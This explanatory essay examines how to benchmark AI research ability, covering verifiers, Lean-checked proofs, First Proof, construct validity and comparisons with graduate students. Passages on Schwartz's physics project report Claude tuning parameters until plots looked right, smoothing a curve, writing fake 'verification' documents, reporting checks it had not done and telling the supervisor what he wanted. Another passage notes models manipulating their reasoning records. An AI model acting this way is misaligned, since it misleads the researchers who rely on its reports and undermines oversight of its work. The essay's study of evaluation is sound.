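# Measuring whether AI can do research, including results that experts cannot readily check

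## What a research-level test is and why marking one has become hard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a stated way of marking the responses. Companies and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and follow progress over time. A typical mathematics benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions and an answer key that its creators worked out in advance. A program, or sometimes a person, compares each response with the key, and the score is the share of responses that match. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine as dataset, answer key and grading. According to the paper, the routine assumes that people produce the questions and answers, that the answers are right by design, and that somebody decided beforehand which skill each question tests.

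A research-level task is the kind of task that comes up in a researcher's own work, such as proving a lemma that a larger argument needs. The author of a school question always has the answer, because an examiner needs it for marking. The answer to a research-level task may be unknown, so the tester may have no answer key and need another way to decide whether an answer is right. Whatever decides this is called the verifier, and it can be a person, a program, a proof checker, an experiment or another AI model.

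Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing the best systems once those systems all score close to the maximum. A gap of a point or two may then reflect only mistakes in the answer key. Researchers call this saturation, and it has happened repeatedly in the short history of AI mathematics tests.

### From school arithmetic to research questions

In 2021 a standard test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first language model to get more than 90% of them right, about three years later. On MATH, a set of competition problems also from 2021, OpenAI's o1 had an almost perfect score by December 2024. Testers had by then turned to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, but xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems as soon as they came out. FrontierMath, which appeared in late 2024,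 consists of questions that take experts hours or days. By December 2025, according to Marro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro could answer 40.7% of the questions in its first three tiers and 31.3% of those in the fourth and hardest.

Each step up took more expert time. Any numerate adult can write an arithmetic problem and check the answer in a few minutes. A good competition problem needs an author with a feel for such problems, though contest organisers produce new ones every year and publish the solutions. A research question needs a specialist who can solve it and a second specialist in the same area to check the solution. There may be only a handful of such people, and all of them have other work. Each generation of tests also saturated sooner than the one before, Marro and colleagues observe, so questions took more work to produce and stayed useful for less time.

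### Where AI stood in December 2026

Those scores now look very out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often they are mentioned in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. In the six months to the start of December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008.

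| Rank by mentions | Resolutions, 1975–2025 | Resolutions since May 2026 | Speed-up per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Counting mentions is a crude measure of importance because it favors problems that are easy to write papers about, but it helps exclude problems nobody cared about. Binder contrasts these results with ten problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025, which were so obscure that few people had noticed the solutions already in the literature. The table also shows that the pace is not much lower for famous problems than for lesser ones, which suggests AI has not just been solving the easy ones. Nor were the systems simply searching for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, about one AI result in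 five was an explicit counterexample, while for human results over the previous decade the share was one in four. Binder concedes that several of the proofs may turn out to be flawed, but argues that the six months would be extraordinary anyway.

The most famous problem on the list was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a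 million-dollar prize, and experienced forecasters had put a 10% chance on any more of them being solved before the end of the year.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians usually take months to confirm a major proof, according to Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, needed about a day to confirm this one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

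### Four ways that marking fails

Marro and colleagues call the situation that testers are gradually entering the "post-comprehension regime". They define it by four conditions, any one of which is enough to stop the usual routine from measuring further progress.

People may no longer be able to write hard enough test questions. Questions that the best systems fail but the examiner can already answer are scarce, because the examiner must first solve a problem that those systems cannot. Hard questions in general are plentiful, since two thirds of Binder's top 100 were still open in December 2026.

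A model could supply the reference answer instead, but people may be unable in practice to confirm that it is right. Marking other systems against an unconfirmed answer measures how far they agree with the model that produced it, and a better system will lose marks wherever it is right and the reference answer is wrong.

Even with a correct answer key, people may be unable to assess a response as a whole. Mathematicians have long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but this does not help them judge a particular proposed proof. Marro and colleagues compare certifying that an entire 50-page proof is valid with deciding whether a single step follows from the previous one, after someone has claimed that it does not. People can often do the second even when they cannot do the first.

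The last condition is the least obvious and perhaps the most awkward in practice. When every system fails a question, the question may be very hard, or its wording may leave out a condition or allow two readings. A teacher can spot a faulty arithmetic problem at once, but an examiner who cannot solve the question sees the same failures in either case, and so cannot confidently call it difficult. The strongest system can even lose marks on a faulty question by answering a legitimate reading that the author never thought of.

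Proof checkers such as Lean remove much of this difficulty, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement, the version of the claim written in Lean's language, matches the original problem. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *From Solvers to Research*, a checker's acceptance establishes only that one exact statement follows from stated axioms. It does not establish that the statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new or significant.

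Machine-checkable answers also cost money to produce. From the little that the laboratories disclose, Binder estimates that computing costs average $110 to solve a problem and $940 to write the solution in Lean. These averages exclude outliers such as the Navier–Stokes problem, which cost about $2.7 million to solve. The comparison is rough, because the first average is based on nine problems and the second on 49, but it may now be cheaper to find an answer than to put it into a form that a machine can mark.

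### Three things people mean by "beyond the experts"

Complaints that AI results have outrun the experts tend to run together three claims that need different remedies.

In some cases, experts have just not checked the result yet. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems, after posing about 4,000 such problems to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later and counted 372 problems, though Williams gives 706 results. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Enough specialists could clear this backlog given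 enough months, but until they do, a score computed from such results is provisional.

A stronger claim is that no expert *can* check the result in reasonable time. This is true of Alpöge's proof if checking means reading. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an ordinary write-up would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first given a figure of more than 250,000, but later called it a joke. A rival draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, is roughly 900 pages long. Masullo showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still working through it. Even a referee who could read 900 pages in six months would need about 33 years to read 60,000.

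A computer did the same job quickly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the machine checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. So a tester who hears that "nobody can check" a result should ask which verifier the claim refers to.

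The third claim is that no expert understands why the result holds. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no person has read the Lean code through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is slightly too strong, because Alpöge has at least an outline. Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), traces the argument to a method of Stepanov's that settles an analogous question in another setting. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. Nobody doubts the theorem, but the field still lacks an explanation that other number theorists can follow and use.

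Checking an argument and explaining it usually went together, because a referee had to follow the argument to approve it. Now the two routinely happen separately. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because the Lean version was not ready.

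A tester can give full marks to a proof that nobody understands, even though understanding is much of the reason for wanting a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers, if and when they understood them. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, wants the profession to care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion", which means explaining a result, refereeing it and finding its right proof.

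### Three situations a tester can face

For somebody designing a test, the practical question is what will decide whether a response is right. How hard the problem feels matters less.

A research-level test is easiest to mark when people already know the answer, perhaps from an unpublished paper. Marking then works much as it does for a school exam, provided the answer has not leaked to the AI system. However, such a test includes only problems that people have already solved, so it cannot measure whether the system can go beyond them.

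In other cases, nobody has the answer, but a verifier can check any answer that a system proposes. This works for problems with a wide generator-verifier gap, where answers are hard to find but easy to check. The Riemann hypothesis was one of these before anybody proved it. Mathlib already contained a formal statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so a tester needed only that statement and a proof checker to mark a proposed proof.

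The remaining answers, including long proofs in ordinary prose and many scientific explanations, can be checked only in part. No available verifier can confirm that the whole answer is correct, but a marker can look for a witness of error, which is a specific, checkable sign that something is wrong, such as a counterexample to one step. A confirmed witness shows that the answer fails as it stands, but failing to find one doesn't show that the answer is correct. Marro and colleagues base a benchmarking method on this asymmetry.

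The way a problem can be checked may change over time. More than half of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof, and each of those could be checked only in part unless a specialist could work through all of it. If someone later writes a complete Lean proof and confirms that the formal statement matches the problem, a machine can check the result. Once the solution is public, the problem has a known answer, and the next model may well have trained on it.

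## Deciding which parts of research to test

Those three situations all begin with a question someone has already chosen. Answering such a question is only part of a researcher's work, so a tester who wants to claim that a benchmark measures research has to decide which other parts it should cover.

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but not yet published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish creating and selecting questions, developing theories for approaching them, and finding and proving the answers. They think most of the important parts of modern research come before the proof. Their example is Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was possible only because Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Hamilton had invented a way to describe how such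 objects change. The table below divides research into smaller parts.

| Activity | What would count as evidence | How reliable the marking is |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Specialists who don't know where the question came from would spend time on it | Poor at first, better after some years |
| Finding what is known | The system finds an earlier result that settles the question or nearly does | Good if the tester knows of such a result; nobody can easily confirm that none exists |
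| Conjecturing | A precise new statement survives attempts to refute it, and others use it | Fair for truth, poor for interest |
| Solving | A complete proof | Good, with a proof checker or expert referees |
| Checking | The system finds real errors, including its own, and passes sound proofs | Good on proofs whose status the tester knows |
| Explaining | A specialist who reads the account can then explain the argument to others | Fair, but slow |
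| Crediting earlier work | The citations contain what the system claims, and cover the sources it used | Good for citations present, weaker for missing ones |
| Building theory | Other people use the new definitions to prove or simplify things | Poor for years |

These activities are hard to separate in practice. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the First Proof organisers dropped one candidate problem, at its author's request, after a model's search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. The model succeeded in finding what was already known, but this made the problem unsuitable for testing whether a model could solve it independently.

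A correct proof can still fail to credit its sources. The geometer Richard Schwartz contributed a problem to the second set that resembled one he had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and several solutions reused its terminology and labels without citing it. Referees would have flagged a person for plagiarism, which a proof checker would not detect.

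A system that checks well should also notice when its own proof is wrong. OpenAI could not tell which of its solutions to First Proof's first set of problems were correct, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). In its third set, in October, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks, so that a system scores better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer. People also need help finding errors in their own proofs. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how its author spent months putting a proof into Lean on a reviewer's advice, and learned exactly where the argument failed.

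Nobody has a good way to grade how well an AI chooses questions or invents concepts. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposals for experiments on either. Even rankings of existing problems by importance are unreliable. Leech and colleagues note that in its October release, OpenAI claimed 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but the ranking reflects AI models' assessments of importance.

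### Tao's five versions of the goal

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, assumes that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks and asks what mathematicians want from problem solving. In the past, solving a hard problem tended to bring other benefits, such as a new technique, a group of people who used it and eventually textbooks, so the number of solved problems could serve as a proxy for those benefits. Tao expects this to stop working once AI systems optimize heavily for that number, and cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The essay starts from a crude goal and corrects it four times. Each version would justify a different benchmark, though Tao does not design any.

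The crude goal is to solve as many open problems as possible, and the matching benchmark counts the solutions that a system offers to a list of them. Choosing the problems at random would prevent a company from showing only its successes. OpenConjecture, the benchmark in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), samples conjectures from recent papers in this way. But counting every solution offered would also give credit for wrong proofs. Mathematicians with public email addresses have long received a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" on the first set of First Proof problems.

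Tao therefore adds verification as a goal. A benchmark for this goal counts only the solutions that a proof checker or expert referees accept, and First Proof's second set was close to such a benchmark. Its referees commented on exposition and citations, but the organisers told them to give any comprehensible and correct solution at least "minor revisions", a passing grade, however poor its writing or citations. The weakness of this goal is that a proof can pass even if nobody understands it, as Tao warned in August, three months before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved.

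The next version requires that mathematicians can understand the result. The third First Proof set moved towards this by having referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch*, 2026). Exposition is hard to mark, though, because a proof can, in Tao's view, be too slickly written. Human authors leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. AI write-ups often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the novel part, in prose that makes every step look equally easy. A marker who rewards fluent prose may therefore give a higher score to a proof that hides where the difficulty lies.

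It would be better to test the reader, for example by giving the write-up to a specialist who has not seen the problem, then asking them to give a talk on the proof and answer colleagues' questions afterwards. Tao similarly proposes that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if they have a formally verified proof.

Tao then adds that the mathematical community should digest and accept the result. Authors and their tools can encourage this but cannot bring it about alone, so a test that ends within a week cannot measure it. A benchmark would have to record over several years whether other mathematicians used the ideas in a proof, and by then the model that produced the proof would be out of date.

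In the final version, the result also enters the definitive theory of its field, stated in its natural generality and connected to neighbouring results. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. Acceptance into Mathlib might serve as a small-scale substitute, since the library's curators look for general, reusable code. Early in 2026, the company Math Inc used AI to write a Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems, which had won her a Fields Medal. The proof fails this test even though Lean fully verified it. Bessis reported that in April its 200,000 lines were still outside the library because they offered no intelligible interface for others to build on.

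Even this version starts from an unsolved problem. Tao gives theory building at least equal weight but leaves it for a separate analysis, so testing all five versions would still not test how well an AI chooses questions.

### The case for testing problem solving alone

First Proof's founders knew about these other activities when they chose to test only proofs. They describe finding answers to selected questions as the "most well-specified, and most measurable stage" of research. A tester can state the task exactly, and experts who disagree about whether a theorem is interesting can still agree that its proof works. The founders presented their choice as a first step and called evaluating higher-level tasks "also essential".

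A better argument, I think many mathematicians would say, is historical.

Theorems used to be good evidence of conceptual innovation. Bessis, a critic of theorem-counting who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, says that solving a big conjecture was a "cryptographic proof" of such innovation. People find proving theorems so hard that they could make progress only by patiently building concepts. Hiring committees could therefore judge careers by theorems, which left less room for favouritism.

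### The case against

Bessis thinks that AI has broken this connection. A model trained on the whole mathematical literature can sometimes solve a problem by combining results from distant papers, without introducing a concept that anyone else can use. In April 2026 he imagined an AI laboratory producing an unintelligible two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, though he said he did not expect this exact scenario. Alpöge's proof arrived after seven months and was more than eight times as long as the one Bessis had imagined.

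Bessis also gives an example from his own work, the theorem he ranks as his second best, which comes from a preprint he never submitted to a journal. The proof took only a few pages once he had the right definitions. The hard part was seeing that a theorem of this kind should exist and finding a framework in which to express it. A benchmark that supplied the definitions and asked for the proof would have tested the easy part.

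Thurston had made the general point long before, in an answer that AMS's *On the purpose of doing mathematics* (2011) reproduces: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." His 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, contains some evidence for this, from a period that would have looked very successful by a count of theorems. As a young mathematician, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field and graduate students had stopped studying it, although plenty of approachable questions remained. Thurston blamed papers that outsiders found too hard to learn from and a system of credit that left little for anyone else to gain.

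Thurston was replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised how he presented some of his work. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that there are several levels of understanding. Informal explanation may be enough to appreciate a subject, but people who want to apply or extend it usually need the written proof, which mathematicians also use to decide what is reliable. Thurston had pointed out that experts believed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that those details were still inconclusive in December 1993. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof the following year, so the experts' confidence was well placed, but the proof had still needed checking.

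Hanna and Larvor (2020) observe in *As Thurston Says* that mathematicians disagree about the nature and purpose of proof, so no single practitioner, including Thurston, can speak for all of them. But the argument does not depend on Thurston's authority. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson conclude more radically, on philosophical grounds, that a proof's formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to have value as a source of knowledge.

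Avigad (2026) complains in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that companies have spent billions of dollars on getting language models to prove theorems, and far less on using AI to detect patterns in mathematical data or search for interesting objects. Benchmarks that count only proofs give companies another reason to keep favoring proofs.

Bessis calls comprehension "unbenchmarkable", but proposes a Mathematical Intelligence Scale on which a perfect First Proof score might earn level 3 out of 10. The higher levels would depend on subjective judgments about concepts and theories, which Bessis accepts. The scale would make headlines more modest, but testers would still have no reliable way to mark its upper levels. For now, the sensible compromise is to keep testing proofs, which can be marked reliably, and to stop calling the result a score for research as a whole.

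### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the tester wants to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where examiners cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and must infer it from answers. Testers can assess construct validity with several kinds of evidence. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the subject, which a proof-only test of "research" does not do. Predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance, for example whether systems that do well on short lemmas go on to produce useful papers.

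Testers can also check whether a score rises and falls with measures of similar abilities (convergent validity) and stays distinct from measures of different ones (discriminant validity). First Proof marks correctness and exposition separately. In its third set, the top system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses had negative average scores for exposition, so a correctness score evidently cannot stand in for a measure of clear writing. Repeating the test would not fix this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover.

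The problem is widespread. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. These came from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed the articles to 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and a team of 29 experts read those and chose the final set. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the ability under test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Two people reviewed a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

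Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from data that happened to be available, and another 27% took some of them from such data. Using such data can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it may not predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it should.

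The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies released themselves, and its percentages do not describe the research-level tests of 2026. Its worked example, the school arithmetic test GSM8K, is still relevant. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning" in general. Concluding that an AI can do research because it can prove research lemmas stretches the evidence in the same way.

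### One system under three definitions

Suppose a tester asks two systems, one careless and one careful, to each write ten short mathematics papers on questions of their own choosing. The careless system gets nine proofs right, but only four of those nine papers cite earlier work properly, and only one of the four addresses a question that a panel of specialists finds worthwhile. The careful system gets six proofs right and cites earlier work properly in all six papers, and the panel finds three of its questions worthwhile. Neither system earns credit for its remaining papers.

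| Meaning of "research-level" | What a paper needs | Careless system | Careful system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can prove new theorems to a specialist's standard | A correct proof | 9 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Can write papers that meet basic scholarly standards | A correct proof and proper citations | 4 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Can carry research from question to result | A correct proof, proper citations and a worthwhile question | 1 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |

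The careless system wins under the definition that covers only proofs and loses under the other two. Combining the scores into one number does not settle which system is better, because the result depends on the weights. If the tester gives correctness 70% of the marks, citations 20% and the choice of question 10%, the careless system wins by 72% to 57%. With equal weights, it loses by 47% to 50%.

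Which row matters depends on how the system will be used. A mathematician who needs a lemma proved, and will supply the question and the references, should look at the first row, while a university deciding whether to let a system run a research programme should look at the last. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a complex ability separately. Publishing all three rows would let both readers find the figure they need. The last row would need the widest margin of error, because another panel might well have preferred different questions.

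## Comparing AI with graduate students and other trainees

A table of component scores is hard to fit into a headline, so people often compare an AI system to a kind of person, such as a college student, a doctoral student or an intern. The comparison can be useful because a supervisor who is told that a new student is a solid second-year can guess what the student knows, which mistakes to look for and how much checking the work will need in a year. But those guesses rest on experience with earlier students, so each guess needs its own evidence before anyone applies it to a language model.

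### Who has made the comparison

The best-known comparison comes from Tao, who gave OpenAI's o1 a hard problem in complex analysis in September 2024. With plenty of hints, the model reached a correct solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas and made some serious mistakes. Tao likened the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The phrase went viral, and Tao soon amended it to a "static simulation" of a graduate student and apologized for implying that one scale of competence fits real students. Tao also told Wong (2024), in *We’re Entering Uncharted Territory for Math*, that the comparison covered only the tedious work a research assistant might do. By March 2026, Tao was calling current models "ready for primetime", as Nicholson (2026) reported in *Terence Tao*, so the earlier remark describes o1 rather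 than current models.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He was describing how it felt to talk to the models. In one measurement reported in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the model matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases, on tasks from more than 40 occupations such as law, logistics and sales. A doctorate certifies something different, that a person has completed a piece of original research.

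In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz took the comparison more literally and supervised Claude Opus 4.5 as if it were a second-year graduate student. Theory students at Harvard mostly take classes in their first year. In their second, they start research on projects with an established method and a clear endpoint, so that the supervisor can check every step. Schwartz chose a project of this kind, correcting the theoretical prediction for the C-parameter at one point where the usual approximations break down. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide.

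Schwartz allowed himself only text instructions and did not edit any files or paste in his own calculations. After two weeks and 110 drafts, in early January 2026, he had a paper containing a new theorem. He estimates that the paper would have taken one to two years with a second-year graduate student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. He concluded that language models were "at the G2 level", Harvard's shorthand for second-year graduate students.

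In autumn 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Bellan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025). On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

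The same announcement shows how much direction the intern needed. In the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the figures leave out those with uncertain outcomes. Kahn noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that the company met the goal according to its own metrics. OpenAI had therefore defined the goal, set the standard for meeting it and judged the result. Its definition of an intern also leaves out training, which is part of the reason employers take on human interns.

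### From exams to research

Universities choose research students largely by their exam results, which works reasonably well for people. Someone who can answer unseen questions on quantum field theory has usually spent years following long arguments and noticing when a calculation has gone wrong, and research needs the same habits. A model can learn to answer the questions from a huge amount of text, and may or may not acquire those habits.

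In 2025, AI was better at coursework than at research. Schwartz judged that by August GPT-5 could do the coursework for basically any course at Harvard. But when he gave all the leading models the C-parameter project in a single instruction that winter, they "all failed pitifully". Mathematics showed a similar gap. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt observed that essentially every frontier model had won gold at the last International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet he thought the open problems that AI had resolved by then were no harder than a middling or easy Olympiad problem.

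The exam results did mean something, since within a year AI systems were solving famous open problems. But the systems did not acquire research skills in the order that academics usually do. Schwartz extrapolated in March 2026 that models would reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoc in about a year. Eight months later, as Williams reported, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, which is far more than departments expect of a postdoc. Meanwhile, ProofCouncil did well on First Proof's third set but wrote up many of its proofs badly.

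*Navigating the AI Crisis* (Aougab, 2026) identifies the assumption behind the ladder, which is that different research abilities go together. Mathematicians have relied on this assumption when they let people who finish off major open problems judge the importance of everything else in the field. Aougab leaves open whether it was ever true of people, but expects it to fail for AI, which can establish new truths while adding almost nothing to anyone's understanding.

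### Measurement invariance

Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. With X for the score, θ for the ability and G for the group, the condition is

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ).

If the condition fails, the same score indicates different levels of research skill in the two groups. As an invented example, suppose a student's expected exam score is 40 plus half of their research skill, measured from 0 to 100. A language model has seen so many textbooks that it scores well even with little research skill, so its expected score is 70 plus a quarter of its skill.

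| Research skill | Student's expected exam score | Model's expected exam score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 60 | 70 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 |

An examiner who has learned from students that a score of 80 corresponds to a skill of 80 would credit the model with twice the skill it has. The error comes from using the students' conversion from score to skill for a model. The exam still ranks students correctly, and in this example it would also rank models correctly against each other if they all followed the same formula.

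Testers can look for this problem by comparing results on individual questions. Each question should be about equally hard for students and AI systems with the same total score. Schwartz's project suggests that the difficulty would often differ. Claude ran each standard cross-check in about five minutes, while a student who did not know how might need two weeks. But Claude kept reverting to textbook conventions even after it had written down the different ones that the paper used, and most students can stick to the paper's conventions once someone has told them to. "Second-year level" averages over these strengths and weaknesses, so it probably doesn't describe any actual second-year student.

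Proving that an exam *is* invariant would require a separate measure of research skill for the AI systems, and a tester who had that measure could use it instead of the exam.

### Where the errors are

Supervisors do not check everything a student writes. A student who does not understand the work usually leaves signs of it, such as a vague sentence or a plot that does not look right, and supervisors know where to look because they once made the same mistakes.

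Some of Claude's errors were familiar, such as stray factors of 2, but others were in places that looked fine. After three days Schwartz had a professional-looking 20-page draft, with plots that matched his expectations because Claude had been adjusting parameters until they did. In a later plot, meant to show the uncertainty in the prediction, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because its effect seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz eventually got a correct version of this plot, and it looks much like the bad one.

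The most serious error was in the formula that the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not spot the error right away. He then spent hours confirming that the formula was wrong. Claude fixed it after he said which part to derive again.

GPT and Claude caught errors in each other's work, and agreement between those two and Gemini was a good sign that the work was correct. But Schwartz still found a few places where all three had missed terms.

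This was one project with one supervisor, and Opus 4.5 is now an old model, so we can't infer much about current systems from the number of errors. But markers still face the problem that polish is weaker evidence of care in an AI's work than in a student's, and a marker who checks only the parts that look shaky may check the wrong parts. Schwartz had deliberately chosen a calculation that he was confident he could do himself, an advantage that markers don't have with the hardest results.

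### Keeping the lesson

Tao told Wong that he was much more patient with graduate students than with AI, because even a student who fails a task completely can learn from it. When corrected, a model would apologise, try another approach for a while and sometimes return to the one that had just failed. A new session started with no memory of earlier ones. Tao guessed that his feedback to GPT-4 might make up 0.00001% of the training data for GPT-5.

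By late 2025, Claude partly avoided losing earlier results by keeping a summary of each task in a file and reading the summaries back before it continued. Schwartz also wrote a file of standing instructions, including one against using phrases such as "this becomes" to skip steps. He found that such files helped a little, but not enough, with Claude's tendency to report checks it had not done.

The system stores what it retains this way in files, and the underlying model doesn't change. If somebody deletes the files or starts another project without them, the system no longer has the lesson, whereas a student takes it to the next job.

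New models do improve on old ones, but this differs from a single trainee's development. In Schwartz's account, the "first-year" was OpenAI's GPT-5 and the "second-year" was Claude Opus 4.5, made by a different company. A tester can test whether a system retains corrections by correcting an error, opening a new session and setting a different problem that invites the same error. Running the test with and without the saved notes would show how much the notes contribute.

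### Defending the work and answering for it

A student who did the work can usually explain it under questioning, because both take much the same understanding. Questioning is a far less reliable test of a model. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas agreed with known results, it repeatedly wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. If he pressed it for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified. A model under examination might therefore retract a correct step or fluently defend a wrong one.

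Reading a model's record of its reasoning is also becoming less useful. Kahn reports that the newest models can manipulate this record and sometimes complete complicated tasks without producing one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Pachocki compares AI to an alien form of life, which suggests that its mistakes may differ from a student's.

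Answering for a piece of work also means accepting the consequences if it is wrong. Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server does not allow this, on the grounds that language models cannot take responsibility. He agreed and declared himself fully responsible. He also remarked that graduate students are often authors of papers they cannot fully understand, and that everyone blames the professor when something is wrong. In this respect AI is quite similar to a graduate student, except that the student will normally take on the responsibility in time.

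### Relaxing supervision: residency and the Utah pilot

Medicine has a formal system for gradually trusting trainees. A newly qualified doctor works for several years as a resident under senior doctors, who allow more independence as they see good work. This works because a resident who has been careful with a hundred patients will probably be careful with the next one, and will usually know when to ask for help.

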